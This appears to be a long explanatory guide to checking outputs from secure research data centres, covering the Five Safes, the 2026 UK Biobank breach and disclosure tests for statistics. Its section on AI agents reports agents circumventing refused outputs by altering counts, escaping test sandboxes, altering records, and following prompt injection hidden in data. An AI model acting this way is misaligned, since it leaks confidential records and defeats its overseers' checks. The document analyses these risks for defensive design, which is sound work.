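# Vetting the outputs of untrusted analysis code: lessons from secure research data centres

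## How secure research data centres work

A secure research data centre is a closed computing environment in which approved researchers can analyse confidential records but cannot take them away. Statistics agencies, health services and data archives run these centres, which are also called trusted research environments in Britain. The records are microdata, with one row for each person, household or firm. The United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE, 2006) used the term in its guidelines to mean data about any single entity of this kind.

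Research data centres exist because older ways of sharing microdata removed too much detail. An agency can strip out names, merge categories and blur values until a file is fit to release, but SDCTools' *Remote access issues*, a chapter of a European handbook on disclosure control, explains that the resulting file no longer meets the needs of serious research. The first centres were rooms at the statistics office, where visiting researchers used a computer with no internet, no email and no way to connect a memory stick. Even in a country as small as the Netherlands, people found the travel a serious problem, and remote log-in has since become common.

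An output is anything a researcher wants to take out of the environment, such as a table, graph, regression, script, report or trained model. Output checking is the review that determines whether an output may leave, and the checker is the person or program that does the review. The checker looks for disclosure, which the British Government Analysis Function's *An introduction to Statistical Disclosure Control (SDC)* (2026) defines broadly as someone learning something new about another person or organisation from released data. Output checkers are concerned with a narrower case, where the output reveals confidential information about a person or firm that a reader could identify.

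### One project, from approval to publication

Britain's Office for National Statistics (ONS) runs the Secure Research Service and counted 868 current projects there in July 2026. Researchers must be accredited before they can join a project. ONS asks for a degree with a substantial share of mathematics or statistics, or three years of quantitative research. Applicants then take a course on data security, personal responsibility and disclosure control, pass a test, and accept a declaration to protect the confidentiality of the data. The UK Statistics Authority normally lists accredited researchers on a public register. People who don't meet the requirements can work under a fully accredited colleague, who is responsible for any breach.

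The project needs its own approval. Reviewers assess its feasibility and ethics, the data owners give their consent, and the UK Statistics Authority accredits it. In the year to September 2026, according to published ONS figures, the median time to approval was 50 working days, and the median wait for data after approval was another 17. Staff create the user accounts and a project space, and connect the requested datasets to it.

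The researcher then connects to the centre's server, sees records without names or addresses, and runs whatever code the question requires, much as in statistical work anywhere. In the remote systems that SDCTools describes, the connection transmits only images of the screen, so the researcher can read a result but cannot download it.

When a result is ready for a paper, the researcher puts the file in a set location inside the environment and asks for its release. Only the support team can move files across the boundary. Alves and Ritchie's *Runners, repeaters, strangers and aliens* describes a typical process in which a member of that team checks the output and either sends it to the researcher's ordinary computer or refuses it. The checker follows either fixed rules or rules of thumb that trained judgement may override. Some centres let their more trusted users check and release their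 own results. Researchers often have to do some work before the check. The Bennett Institute's *Output checking helps to keep private data safe* (2025) says that users of OpenSAFELY, a platform for research on the records of English general practitioners, must first look for disclosure themselves, then explain on a form what each file shows and which protections they have applied.

ONS has used a single level of clearance since June 2024, according to ADR UK's *New process at the ONS aims to speed up output clearance* (2024). Once an output is cleared, it can appear in a publicly available article.

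### The Five Safes

ONS groups these controls under five headings, the Five Safes, and data holders in many other countries do the same. The scheme dates from 2003, when it served to describe ONS's secure centre of the time, the Virtual Microdata Laboratory. Desai, Ritchie and Welpton, in *Five Safes*, attach a question to each heading, which in slightly simplified form are these:

- Safe projects: is this use of the data appropriate?
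- Safe people: will the researchers use the data appropriately?
- Safe settings: how well does the centre prevent misuse?
- Safe data: how much could the records themselves reveal about someone?
- Safe outputs: are the results free of disclosure?

The word "safe" is a little misleading, because Desai and colleagues mean it as a scale. Under "safe data", the data holder judges how identifiable the records are, but the records need not be anonymous. Desai and colleagues want the data holder to answer each of the five questions separately and then judge the answers together. If anyone can download a file, the data holder has no control over projects, people or settings, so the data must be harmless by itself. A research data centre keeps its data detailed and relies on controls under the other four headings to make up for the added risk.

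Publication removes much of this protection, because the controls on projects, people and settings do not extend beyond the centre. Readers of a journal article have passed no test and accepted no declaration, and they work at ordinary computers with a search engine and any other datasets they have. Alves and Ritchie argue that research data centres manage confidentiality at the point of access but create a new risk through publication. They consider this risk greater than with the thinned-out files that agencies license to researchers, because the results come from much more detailed data. The output check is the data holder's last control before the information becomes permanently public.

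Desai and colleagues include the fifth heading because even trained and well-meaning people make mistakes (dishonest authors are a separate problem). Their example is a researcher tempted to write that "Company X accounts for almost all of the variation". This may be a sound remark about a regression, but it is also a statement about one firm's confidential return.

### Three kinds of access

Centres differ in how freely researchers may write code, and so in how much the data holder can know in advance about the outputs.

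Interactive work on the full records, as at ONS, gives researchers the most freedom. They can look at individual rows, try a model and switch to another if they dislike it. Desai and colleagues think this convenience offers some protection, because people who can work in a familiar way have less reason to look for ways round the restrictions.

Under remote execution, researchers submit a program as a job and never see the records. The data holder's computer runs the program and returns the results. SDCTools describes a form in which staff check both the script, before running it, and the results. In the script, they look for commands that would list individual cases or print the residuals of a regression (the gap between the model's prediction and the true value for each person). LISSY, the system through which the data archive LIS opens its income and wealth microdata, is much faster. Users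 submit programs written in R, SAS, SPSS or Stata, with a few departures from normal syntax. Aggregated results come back as plain text, usually within a couple of minutes, according to LIS. LIS also supplies small artificial sample files that users can download to find errors beforehand, and warns them not to draw conclusions from the contents.

OpenSAFELY also runs analyses as submitted jobs. The researcher first describes the dataset that the study needs in ehrQL, a query language for health records. OpenSAFELY then generates random dummy records, which the researcher uses to develop the analysis in Python, R or Stata on an ordinary computer. When the code works, the researcher puts it on GitHub, a public code-sharing site, and submits it. The platform runs it on the real records inside the data centres that already hold them, and logs every job on a public web page. The summary tables,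 graphs and log files then appear in Airlock, a viewing tool inside the secure environment. The Bennett Institute notes that many of these results never leave that environment. For results that a researcher wants to take out, OpenSAFELY's *Permitted Outputs Policy* allows only aggregated data and requires two trained checkers to review each request independently. If the checkers refuse a request, they explain why and, where they can, suggest a change that would make the output acceptable. Approved files go to a server outside the secure environment and can then be made public.

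Query servers give users the least freedom. They accept only predefined commands, and the confidentiality checks are built into the software. Statistics Norway and Sikt, the Norwegian agency for shared services in education and research, have run one called microdata.no since 2018. Its users can link and analyse more than 700 variables from the national registers. Schnelle, Gløersen and Sjøberg explain in *Microdata.no* that users cannot inspect or export the records, and that the software anonymises every result before showing it. Projects therefore need no approval. Once an employer has signed a contract, its staff can immediately use any data in the service for any analysis. In terms of the Five Safes, microdata.no has largely given up control over projects and relies mainly on controls over settings and outputs.

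DataSHIELD, an open-source project that began in 2009, applies the same idea to data in several institutions at once. The analyst sends a command to a server at each institution. Each server runs it on its own records and returns only summary statistics, which the software can then combine. According to Avraam, Wilson and colleagues (*DataSHIELD*, 2025), the result is in most cases mathematically identical to the one from pooling all the records in one place. The commands are special versions of functions in the language R. A parser on the server rejects any command that is not on the permitted list, and any text argument with characters that could carry malicious code. A permitted function either creates an object on the server and sends back a status message, or returns an aggregate result. DataSHIELD has no equivalent of R's print command, which would display the data, and its regression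 functions do not return residuals.

The two teams differ in how much they promise. Schnelle and colleagues write that users cannot manipulate the tool to reveal confidential information. Avraam and colleagues hold that no one can eliminate the risk without severely limiting the research, and aim to make disclosure unlikely. The more modest claim seems the better one to plan on, and Statistics Norway does monitor its users for signs that someone is trying to extract confidential information. Query servers also limit the range of possible analyses. Alves and Ritchie, who admire the Norwegian system, still think that detailed analysis requires access to the full microdata.

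### Why the check falls on outputs

Vetting code instead of results is difficult because statisticians work largely by trial and error. A researcher may submit many scripts before one yields a usable model, and staff have to read them all because the data holder cannot tell in advance which one it will be. SDCTools lists this among the main drawbacks of remote execution. In interactive work, there may be no finished script to read until the project is nearly over.

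Reading the code also can't establish whether a result is disclosive, because that depends on the records. Ritchie gives an example in *Statistical disclosure detection and control in a research environment*, written when he worked at ONS. Hundreds of companies may share one five-digit industry code, while another code covers a single company, such as a government monopoly. The same line of code, adding up turnover by industry, will therefore produce a harmless total for the first industry and a single company's turnover for the second.

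Ritchie argues more broadly that research outputs are unpredictable. An agency that publishes official tables knows what they will look like and can test them for weaknesses, but researchers transform variables, pick unusual subsamples, join datasets that nobody has joined before, and fit many kinds of models. He compares the data holder to someone who must build an enclosure without knowing whether it will hold birds, fish or insects, and calls this "building a zoo, not a cage".

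By contrast, the data holder can restrict what leaves the centre as tightly as it likes. OpenSAFELY's *Requesting release of research outputs* limits releases to a few file types, mainly tables, images and plain text. For each group of files, the researcher must describe the variables, the population behind the figures, and any other table that could disclose confidential information when combined with those files. The same rules forbid researchers to read an unreleased figure aloud to a colleague, copy it onto paper or show it on a shared screen. The checker therefore receives a limited set of familiar file types with an explanation, however much code has run inside. DataSHIELD tightly controls the commands researchers can use, but it still tests the result before it leaves the server.

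### AI agents, leakage and hidden payloads

Organisations that let AI agents work on sensitive data face a similar problem. An AI agent is an AI model that writes and runs code and takes other actions over many steps to complete a task. Researchers at University College London, writing for DARE UK, a British programme concerned with sensitive data, note that agents can also find and fix their own mistakes with little human input, and hope that research data centres will offer their users locally run models. A company might give an agent its sales database and get back some tables, the script that made them and a page or two of prose. One of the agents in *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (2026), a joint exercise by the Singapore AI Safety Institute and its Korean counterpart, had a job of this kind. Across the exercise, agents leaked sensitive data during routine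 work, with no attacker present and even though they had instructions on how to handle the data. As in a research data centre, the code is free-form, nobody can list the results in advance, and everything has to pass through an exit that the data holder controls. But accreditation has no obvious counterpart. The data holder cannot make an agent take a course or deter it with the threat of being struck off a register, so more depends on the output check.

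An output check must cover both leakage and hidden payloads. Leakage is confidential information leaving in an output, by accident or design. For example, a researcher may release a chart as a file that still contains the values used to draw it, one for each patient, though none can be read on the page. The research data centres of the German statistical offices therefore require graphs in a format that cannot carry the underlying values. A hidden payload is content that someone has deliberately placed in an output and that the output's stated purpose does not need, such as encoded records, executable code or instructions to an AI reader. For example, a script released with a correct and harmless table may contain a long list of "test values" that is really a few hundred encoded patient records. Checking every cell of the table would not reveal them. This payload is also leakage, but malicious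 code in the same place would reveal nothing about any patient, so a check for disclosure alone would give no grounds for stopping it.

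## Deciding whom the check must guard against

Before setting up an output check, a data holder has to decide whether it must guard against honest mistakes or deliberate theft. A table with a single patient in one cell is probably an oversight, but someone who hides patient records in a script is trying to take them. A checker can take a good deal on trust when expecting honest mistakes, but not when expecting theft.

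Code authors fall roughly into three kinds: those who make mistakes, those who cut corners, and those who mean to extract data. Any of them may write untrusted code, meaning the data holder does not rely on the author's good faith or competence.

### What each kind of author submits

Mistakes are by far the most common reason for refusing an output. One researcher tabulates a rare illness by district and forgets that one district has a single case. A checker can catch this because the count is below the threshold, the smallest number of people or firms that must lie behind a published figure. Another researcher sends only weighted figures, which scale a sample up to the whole population, so an estimate of 4,000 people may rest on two survey respondents. The checker can catch this too by asking for the unweighted counts. The researcher wants the output to be safe, so will normally supply them.

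Mistakes are also the best-supported reason for having a check. Green, Kendal and colleagues (2024) find good evidence in *Setting up output checking processes*, a guide for data services, that researchers make errors and lose focus, so a service cannot rely on them to produce safe outputs unaided. Most researchers learn quickly. Over seven years at ONS's Virtual Microdata Laboratory, fewer than five of more than 800 trained researchers had to repeat the course.

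An author who cuts corners knows the procedure and finds it a nuisance. They send a complete log file when three tables would do, or confirm that the work is within the project's scope without thinking about it. After a refusal, they change as little as possible and try again. Green and colleagues call it a weak but necessary assumption that people who resubmit an output are genuinely trying to correct it. A checker can notice much of this behaviour because the same faults recur. Sanctions also tend to suit the offence, because someone who cuts corners wants to save time, and a data service can put their requests through a slower procedure or eventually refuse them access.

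Checkers never see other short cuts, such as lending a colleague a password or showing a figure at a conference before anyone has cleared it for release. It is also hard for checkers to notice when a researcher drifts away from the approved project. Green and colleagues know of two cases in which checkers caught this, both involving output on an obviously different subject. They doubt that a checker could successfully challenge a project on low pay for producing statistics on commuting or housing.

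Carelessness does the most damage where the data holder cannot check what researchers release. UK Biobank, a charity that holds health and genetic data on half a million British volunteers, let researchers download records to their own computers until 2024. Journals commonly ask authors to publish their code, and some researchers posted theirs on GitHub with participants' records attached. An investigation in March 2026 found dozens of such leaks, The Next Web reported. About 700 institutions had not confirmed that they deleted their copies after their contracts ended.

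An author who means to extract data wants the records themselves. The crude way is to submit a file of them as results, but a checker who opens the file will see one row for each person and refuse it. A more careful author disguises the records inside output that a real project might produce and writes a false explanation to go with it. The checker may see nothing wrong. The request may even look better than average, since this author has every reason to be tidy, brief and polite.

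### The good-faith assumption

Most British centres use principles-based checking, in which trained judgement may override rules of thumb. The specialists who set out the case for it in 2015 assumed that researchers are well-intentioned and want to produce good statistics. They acknowledged that although a checker might spot some unauthorised outputs, a user determined to break the rules could disguise the data, for example in the output of a complex model.

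They knew of no academic who had maliciously breached confidentiality. They knew of many researchers who had made honest mistakes, and of a smaller number who had deliberately ignored procedures for their own convenience, without intending to disclose anything. They concluded that a check designed to catch malicious attacks had no realistic chance of success and would make clearance much slower and more expensive. A centre that seriously feared an attack would do better to examine user logs and program code, which it would need anyway as evidence in a disciplinary case. They thought the threat itself should be tackled by controlling who gets access and for which projects.

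The same specialists expected any system of output checking to have trouble with a user who set out to breach it. Rules-based checking, which applies fixed rules without exceptions, has a further weakness, though it may sound like the safer choice against a thief. A researcher who has the rules on a hand-out knows exactly what an output must look like to pass, and a checker who finds a compliant table oddly elaborate has no ground for refusing it. A principles-based checker has no duty to release anything and can ask what the table is for.

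The checking procedure depends on the assumption that researchers act in good faith. Checkers save time by asking the person who made an output how many people are behind each figure and whether one firm dominates a total, since that person usually knows best. They also consider exception requests, in which a researcher argues for releasing an output that fails a rule of thumb. If the researcher lies, the checker may be judging the request on false information.

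Green and colleagues list three assumptions about the stage at which a researcher generates outputs: that the researcher is not falsifying them to extract data, is not hiding information in the file, and is telling the truth when requesting an exception. They rate each assumption as reasonable and supported by good evidence. Their minimum standard for a researcher includes having no malicious intent and being able to tell the checkers where the files are.

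If a determined user can disguise data so that no checker sees it, a centre will have no known cases whether or not anyone has done it, so the lack of known cases is weak evidence that users will not steal data. Motive is a better reason to assume this. An academic can already analyse the records inside the centre, gains little by owning a copy, and would risk a career by stealing one. That argument is fairly strong for a few hundred accredited researchers in one country, but it weakens as the number of users grows and the data gain market value.

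### A deliberate breach in 2026

Both conditions applied at UK Biobank, which had more than 28,000 researchers on its mailing list. On 14 April 2026, an anonymous email told the charity that someone was offering participants' records for sale on a Chinese consumer website. UK Biobank's *Oversight Committee Report* (2026) describes three such listings, one of which offered tables covering all 500,000 participants, with coded diagnoses. The records had no names or addresses, and the committee believes nobody bought them.

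By then most researchers had to work on a closed online platform. It blocked downloads of the original data files but let researchers export their own results, and nobody checked what those results contained. UK Biobank believes the people involved modified the records and exported them. UK Biobank says it follows the Five Safes, but under "safe outputs" it reviewed researchers' publications, not the files they exported.

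This was deliberate, and it qualifies the advice to deal with malice by vetting people. UK Biobank ran background checks on researchers, screened them and their institutions against sanctions lists, and required training and a signed contract. Yet in two of the three cases, according to the hospitals, the person who exported the data was not registered on the project and had used a registered colleague's account. One was a postgraduate researcher and the other a temporary employee. The committee had little means of verifying the hospitals' explanations and does not know the sellers' motives. In each of these two cases, a thief may have depended on someone who was only careless, either sharing a login or failing to protect it.

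Logs did not reveal the theft either. The company that runs the platform checks for unusual downloads only after they happen, and UK Biobank's own searches for exposed data had missed the listings. An independent expert appointed by the committee thought the charity might not have found out without the email.

Inoue (2026), in *Ethics of Health Data Infrastructures*, uses the incident to argue that approval before access cannot be relied on so heavily. He wants oversight to continue as long as anyone is using the data, with audit logs tied to institutions that must answer for what happens. This would complement vetting, which still keeps out some bad applicants and gives the rest something to lose.

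UK Biobank closed its platform and turned to controls on outputs. In *A message to our participants*, its chief executive, Collins, promised a strict limit on the size of exported files and daily monitoring for suspicious behaviour. He hoped to let researchers keep exporting their results. A later notice to researchers, *UKB-RAP*, announced a stricter plan, under which the platform would return in phases from September 2026, first with no downloads, then with a manual output check of limited capacity, and by early 2027 with an automated one.

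The committee writes that once an output check is in place, such an incident "should no longer be possible". That is probably right for this incident, since a competent checker would recognise a table of participants even after some editing, but it is too hopeful about theft in general. A size limit that stops half a million rows may let through a few hundred, and the 2015 warning about disguised data still applies. The breach is evidence that people will steal research data, but it did not test how well checkers would cope with a careful thief, because UK Biobank had no output check.

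### AI agents as authors

An AI agent can act like any of the three kinds, possibly all in the same job. The leaks in the Singaporean and Korean exercise would look like ordinary mistakes to a checker, but an agent can also produce what a corner-cutter or a thief would submit. Whether it can "mean" to do any of this hardly matters for checking.

Prompt injection can make an honest user's agent leak data to an attacker. The attacker places text in the data that the agent obeys as an instruction. A language model receives both its task and its material as text, and cannot reliably tell which parts to obey and which only to read. Suppose a company asks an agent to summarise customer complaints, and one complaint tells the reader to add the details of the largest accounts. A human analyst would find this odd and carry on, but an agent may comply. The customer who wrote the complaint would then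 have influenced the output without being vetted or appearing in any user log. If the company publishes the summary, the customer can read the account details there.

Confidential research data can also contain such text, for instance in doctors' notes or open survey answers. UK Biobank withholds unedited free text because it could identify people. This rule also removes the most obvious place to hide injected instructions, but a centre that studies clinical notes could hardly adopt it.

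The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) often tests agents that need to use outside services. AISI's *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?* says such an agent might send out sensitive information because of a prompt injection or because of its own reasoning. The agent's own reasoning can cause this without an attacker, since the agent is working towards a goal and may treat a restriction as one more obstacle. If a checker refuses a regional table because two districts have too few people, an agent could finish its task by merging the districts, as a good researcher would, but also by changing the counts or moving the refused figures into the accompanying prose.

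Several disclosures from 2026 show that this is a real concern. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that some of Anthropic's strongest models gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests, after a misunderstanding with a testing partner left the environment connected to the internet. OpenAI had also disclosed that its models reached real-world systems during testing. In October, AISI published an analysis of why Anthropic's model Mythos 5 had pursued an unsanctioned attack. AISI had also asked an agent in an isolated environment to learn what it could about its surroundings, and the agent worked out who was running it. Each time AISI tightened the restrictions, the agent found another way to get the same information.

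AISI told its agent to explore, so the result is better evidence of ability than of inclination, and a cybersecurity test encourages a model to attack things. None of the agents was preparing statistics for release. Still, these cases suggest that a restriction may fail after someone has imposed it, and that an agent may leave by a route that no one checks. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that the company has since added software that blocks escape attempts as they happen.

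Green and colleagues' assumptions about researchers therefore fit agents poorly. Anthropic has published case studies of agents altering records, hiding a code change and mislabelling a transcript, which is close to what the guide assumes researchers do not do. The case studies show that agents can do such things, but not how often they do. Still, a checker who relies on an agent's account of its own output needs some reason to believe it, and an agent, unlike a researcher, does not risk its career by being dishonest.

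The assumption about resubmission, already weak, is weaker for agents. Green and colleagues suggest reminding difficult researchers that they are wasting their own time. An agent can produce fifty versions of a table in an afternoon, and it learns from every helpful explanation of a refusal which test to get past next. The guide sets no general limit on resubmissions, which is sensible for people, but a data holder would probably want one for agents.

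Agents also make it easier for a dishonest person to disguise records in a plausible output. This used to take some skill and patience, but an agent can now write the code. Agents weaken the advice to vet people more than they weaken the 2015 advice to look at logs and code, because a data holder can record every command that an agent runs, provided that the agent cannot edit the record.

For vetted researchers, it still seems reasonable to design the output check around mistakes and short cuts. The check should also refuse crude theft that is visible in the output, while logs, code review and account controls remain the main defence against careful theft. For agents, the data holder should not presume honesty, and the checker should confirm the important facts independently, starting with the number of people behind each figure. The table below compares what an output check can do against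 each type of author.

| Author | What output checking can catch | What it cannot catch |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher who makes mistakes | Small counts, missing unweighted figures, remarks that single out a person or firm | Risks that depend on other releases the checker does not know about |
| Researcher who cuts corners | Bulky log files, repeated faults, work on an obviously different subject | Shared passwords, figures shown before clearance, gradual drift from the approved project |
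| Person who means to extract data | Files of individual records, crude attempts to relabel them | Records well disguised in a plausible output, anything that leaves by another route |
| AI agent that works around a restriction | Figures that fail an independent recount, refused content that reappears elsewhere in the output | Tampering with the data or records on which the recount relies, actions that bypass the exit |
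| AI agent that obeys injected text | Visible confidential details that the task did not call for | The same details in disguise, the source of the instruction unless someone reads the data or the log |

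## Checking statistics for disclosure

Most outputs from a research data centre are statistics, and a checker first identifies the type of each one. A count can expose a person in a different way from an average or a regression, so the tests differ. In *The SACRO guide to statistical output checking*, Ritchie (2023) sets out the risks, tests and remedies for each type, assuming that researchers act in good faith.

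### Frequency tables

A frequency table gives the number of people or firms in each category, and its most obvious disclosure risk is a small cell. *Ensuring the confidentiality of statistical outputs from the ADRN* (Lowthian and Ritchie, 2017), a guide for a British data research network, includes a table of 38 men by ethnic group and state of health. Only one man is in the "other" ethnic group, and he is in very bad health. An acquaintance who knows that he took part can find him by his ethnic group and learn about his health. The table also includes six Asian men, one in good health and five in bad, so the healthy one can tell that the other five are in bad health.

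The usual test is a threshold for the minimum number of contributors to a statistic. The *Handbook on Statistical Disclosure Control for Outputs* (Griffiths, Greci and colleagues, 2019) uses company turnover to explain why the threshold must be at least three. Suppose a sector has two companies and a published turnover of £1,000,000. Company A turned over £400,000, so it can subtract that from the total to learn that its rival turned over £600,000. If there is a third company and the total is £1,200,000, A can learn only that its two rivals turned over £800,000 between them.

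Few centres now use a threshold of three, which Alves and Ritchie no longer consider adequate. Most British centres that use rules of thumb set the threshold at ten, and a few set it as high as thirty. OpenSAFELY researchers must redact any statistic that describes five or fewer patients, according to the Bennett Institute's *'Safe Outputs' and Statistical Disclosure Control in OpenSAFELY*.

*Magnitude tabular data*, a chapter of the European handbook on disclosure control by Hundepool, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues (2024), argues, however, that a minimum above three normally makes little sense. A higher minimum is meant to protect against firms that pool their figures to work out a competitor's, but an agency cannot know how large such a pool might be. If 99 of the 100 firms in a cell publish their accounts, anyone can subtract their figures from the cell total to find the last firm's, but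 no agency would want a minimum of 101.

Research centres have other reasons for going above three. A higher threshold leaves a margin for error and makes it harder to isolate one person by differencing, which means subtracting one released figure from another. It also helps when a small group answers a question with only a few possible answers. If three people rate their health from 1 to 5 and the mean is 4.67, two of them must have answered 5 and the other 4. These are good reasons to go above three, but not to choose ten over eight or twelve, and Ritchie calls the choice arbitrary.

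The checker also has to make sure that the people or firms in a cell are independent of one another. Seven people from one family should count as one, and so should four doctors' surgeries that belong to the same health body.

Percentages need the same test as counts, because the paper usually gives the group size, which lets a reader convert a percentage into a count. Suppose a researcher writes that 90% of 20 men returned to work after an illness. A reader can work out that two men did not return, so the researcher has in effect published a cell of two. The checker should therefore work out the complement of any percentage reported alone. Rounding the percentage does not help much in a small group. A reader can recover the exact count from a whole-number percentage in a group of up to 100 people, and from a percentage with one decimal place in a group of up to about 1,000.

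A reader can sometimes use an odds ratio to reconstruct the table behind it. In one of Ritchie's examples, 82 of 313 smokers have a disease, as do 7 of 632 non-smokers. The odds ratio is (82 × 625) ÷ (231 × 7), or about 31.7. The ratio doesn't show any of the four counts, but a paper would probably also give the number of smokers, non-smokers and people with the disease, and a reader can combine those totals with the ratio to recover the seven. The checker should ask for the underlying table and test that instead. With a threshold of ten, this table fails because only seven non-smokers have the disease.

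A large group offers no protection if everyone in it shares a trait. If a survey reports that all 20 men in it have used cannabis, a reader who knows that a particular man took part also knows that he has used cannabis. The same would be true of 2,000 men. This is called class disclosure. A threshold cannot detect it, so the checker has to look for zeros and full cells as well as small numbers. For example, a table of education by income that shows no unqualified people in the top half of earners reveals that every unqualified person in the data earns no more than the median.

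Many zeros are harmless. A structural zero follows from the definitions. In British data for 2002, no 16- or 17-year-olds earned less than the minimum wage, because there was no minimum wage for that age group. Ritchie also describes "evidential" zeros, which everyone expects but which are not guaranteed, such as the number of 16-year-olds with a degree. If that cell is not empty, the checker should look closely, since a graduate that young has probably been in the newspapers and could be identified.

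An output that fails one of these tests may still be safe to publish. The table of 38 men includes five black men, all in fair health. Lowthian and Ritchie imagine that a John Smith tells his local paper he was one of the black men in the survey. If the survey had only five black men, readers now know he was in fair health. If it had fifteen, and the table covers only those who gave usable information about their income, readers probably can't tell whether he is in the table.

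### Totals and means

When a table adds up money instead of people, one contributor may account for nearly all of the total, which is called dominance. The European handbook gives the example of a region with 51 mining companies, one of which has 99% of the turnover. The cell would pass a threshold of fifty companies, but anyone who knows which company is largest can estimate its turnover from the total to within about 1%. Means carry the same risk, because a reader who knows the number of companies can calculate the total from the mean.

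A cell might give the total turnover of twelve firms as 1,000, of which the largest firm has 900, the second has 60, and the other ten have 40 between them. The cell passes a threshold of ten firms. But the second firm can subtract its own 60 and estimate the largest at 940, which is only 4.4% too high. An outsider can say only that the largest has at most 1,000, which is 11% too high. If firms do not pool their figures, no other contributor can estimate the largest firm's turnover more closely than the second-largest can, so the tests focus on that estimate.

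There are two common tests. Let X be the total, and let x₁ and x₂ be the largest and second-largest contributions.

- **The NK test:** the cell is unsafe if the n largest contributions make up more than k% of X. With n = 2 and k = 90, the twelve-firm cell fails, because the top two firms hold 96%.
- **The p% test:** the cell is unsafe if X − x₁ − x₂ is less than p% of x₁. With p = 10, the cell fails again, because the remaining 40 is only 4.4% of 900.

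The p% test measures the second firm's error directly. That firm's estimate, X − x₂, is too high by X − x₂ − x₁. If a cell passes with p = 10, the estimate is at least 10% too high.

These definitions follow *Magnitude tabular data*, and anyone who programs the p% test should check them there, since other texts word it differently. *A Multi-Language Toolkit for the Semi-Automated Checking of Research Outputs* (Preen, Albashir and colleagues, 2022) describes adding up the smallest N − 3 contributions, which would leave out the third-largest firm as well, so the sum would no longer equal the second firm's error.

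Some agencies look only at the largest firm's share, which the handbook considers inadequate. Suppose two firms have 50,000 and 49,000 out of a total of 100,000. The largest has only half, well below a limit of 90%, but the second can estimate the largest firm's value at 51,000, which is only 2% too high. The NK test with n = 2 catches this case, but it can be too strict. If two firms have 450 each and ten others have 90 in all, the top two hold 91% and the cell fails, even though each of them can only estimate the other's value at 540, which is 20% too high. For this reason the handbook prefers the p% test.

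Neither test makes sense for amounts that can be negative, such as profits. The data holder also has to choose p. Lowthian and Ritchie suggest 5% for data that are not very sensitive, 15% for moderately sensitive data and 25% for very sensitive data. The twelve-firm cell fails even at 5%. According to the handbook, the agency must keep these settings secret. If the second firm knew that a cell had passed with p = 10%, it could divide its estimate by 1.1 to get a tighter upper limit on its rival's figure.

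It is less clear how much dominance matters in research. A checker cannot see it in a printed total, so the researcher has to supply the largest values. Ritchie thinks it rarely has a practical effect, and would worry only when three conditions all hold: outsiders can easily tell who is in the group, the largest couple of members are each as big as all the rest combined, and those members are easy to identify. BP and Shell may dominate the turnover of the British oil industry, but he thinks they probably know far more about each other than they could learn from a total. This seems reasonable for large rivals, but is less reassuring in another of his examples, a small village where a Premier League footballer dominates average pay, because the neighbours may have no other way to learn what the footballer earns.

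### Extremes, medians, survival tables and graphs

A maximum often belongs to one person. It is also a class disclosure, because everyone else in the data must have the same value or less. The checker should ask whether the value is informative. One of Ritchie's tables gives men's hourly wages from £7.60 to £59.93. The lower figure is the legal minimum in his example, so it reveals nothing about anyone. The upper figure is about £120,000 a year, which would be remarkable for a teacher but not for a senior lawyer. Software cannot make this distinction, so Ritchie's simplest advice for automatic checking is to block every minimum and maximum unless the researcher asks for an exception. Rounding a revealing maximum, such as £59.93 to £60, does not help, so the researcher should leave it out or give a capped value such as "£40 or more".

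Medians and other percentiles are less risky, because a reader needs to know where a person ranks before learning anything about them. The checker applies the threshold to the number of people on each side of the percentile. The same table covers 132 men and 80 women, so the top tenth contains 13 men but only 8 women. With a threshold of ten, the checker can release the 90th percentile for men but not for women. Both medians pass easily. A common mistake is to count the people who earn exactly the median wage, but that number is irrelevant to the test.

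A survival table follows a group over time and shows how many remain, for example in hospital or in a study. Ritchie argues that such a table can be released even if only one patient left on a given day, although older guidance treats each step as a cell and would fail it. Everyone in the table has the same listed characteristics and differs only in when they left. A reader could therefore pick out the one patient who left on day 11 only by already knowing the date, and would learn almost nothing new. Ritchie asks instead that enough people be present at the start and the end, and that the table count days from each patient's entry rather than give calendar dates.

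The checker should also look for people who stayed unusually long. In one example, 2,300 patients enter a study. The second-last leaves on day 112 and the last on day 206. A neighbour who knew only that someone's treatment had lasted a very long time could learn from the table exactly how long. The remedy is right-censoring, which means ending the table while several patients still remain.

This advice is recent, and other checkers may not follow it. A month earlier, members of the same team still wanted each step of a survival graph to meet the threshold (Derrick, Green and colleagues, *Towards a comprehensive theory and practice of output SDC*, 2023). Griffiths and colleagues recommend that researchers supply the underlying table with the graph, but Derrick and colleagues think this increases the risk, because exact numbers are much easier to read from a table.

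Most other graphs also have an equivalent table. A pie chart or histogram shows frequencies and a box plot shows percentiles, so the checker starts with the tests for those. Scatter plots are harder because each point is usually one person, and a strict threshold would rule out nearly every plot. Ritchie gives the example of a 2002 plot of hourly wages by age, in which one 19-year-old earns about £70 an hour. The person might be an actor or a footballer, but Ritchie finds no likely way for a reader to identify them and would release the plot. He would reconsider if the data came from a single company, where everyone could guess that the highest point was the chief executive. If a graph seems risky, the researcher can round the values before plotting them, which also protects against readers who extract the points from the image file.

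### Regressions

A regression estimates how an outcome such as pay varies with other characteristics. Each coefficient depends on everyone's data, so a reader can't normally use it to work out one person's data. The exceptions are cases where the model fits some people exactly.

The first check is on the residual degrees of freedom, the number of observations minus the number of coefficients, including the intercept. Suppose a researcher fits a straight line for pay by age to only two people. A straight line has two coefficients, so there are no residual degrees of freedom, and the line passes through both points. If the published result is pay = 5 + 0.3 × age, a reader who knows that the two people are 30 and 50 can work out that they earn £14 and £20 an hour. With hundreds of people, the line doesn't pass through every point, so the reader can only roughly predict each person's pay. Preen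 and colleagues give ten residual degrees of freedom as the typical minimum.

A regression can also reveal the same information as a table of means. Suppose the only explanatory variables in a regression of pay are whether a person is male, whether the person is white, and the combination of the two. Sums of the coefficients then give the mean pay of each of the four groups. Statisticians call such a model saturated. The checker should treat the output as a table of means and ask how many people are in each group. Ritchie reports that when a saturated model appeared in an exam for output checkers, the vast majority of candidates failed to notice it.

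A more serious problem arises from an indicator variable, which is 1 for people with some characteristic and 0 for everyone else. Suppose the data include only one judge, and the researcher fits this model:

pay = a + b × age + d × judge

The usual method, least squares, minimises the sum of the squared errors. The coefficient d affects only the judge's prediction, so least squares can make her error exactly zero without making any other prediction worse. If a is 6, b is 0.2, d is 31 and the judge is 60 years old, her pay is 6 + 12 + 31, or £49 an hour, apart from any rounding of the coefficients. With 500 people in the data, the model is not saturated, and its 497 residual degrees of freedom easily pass that check.

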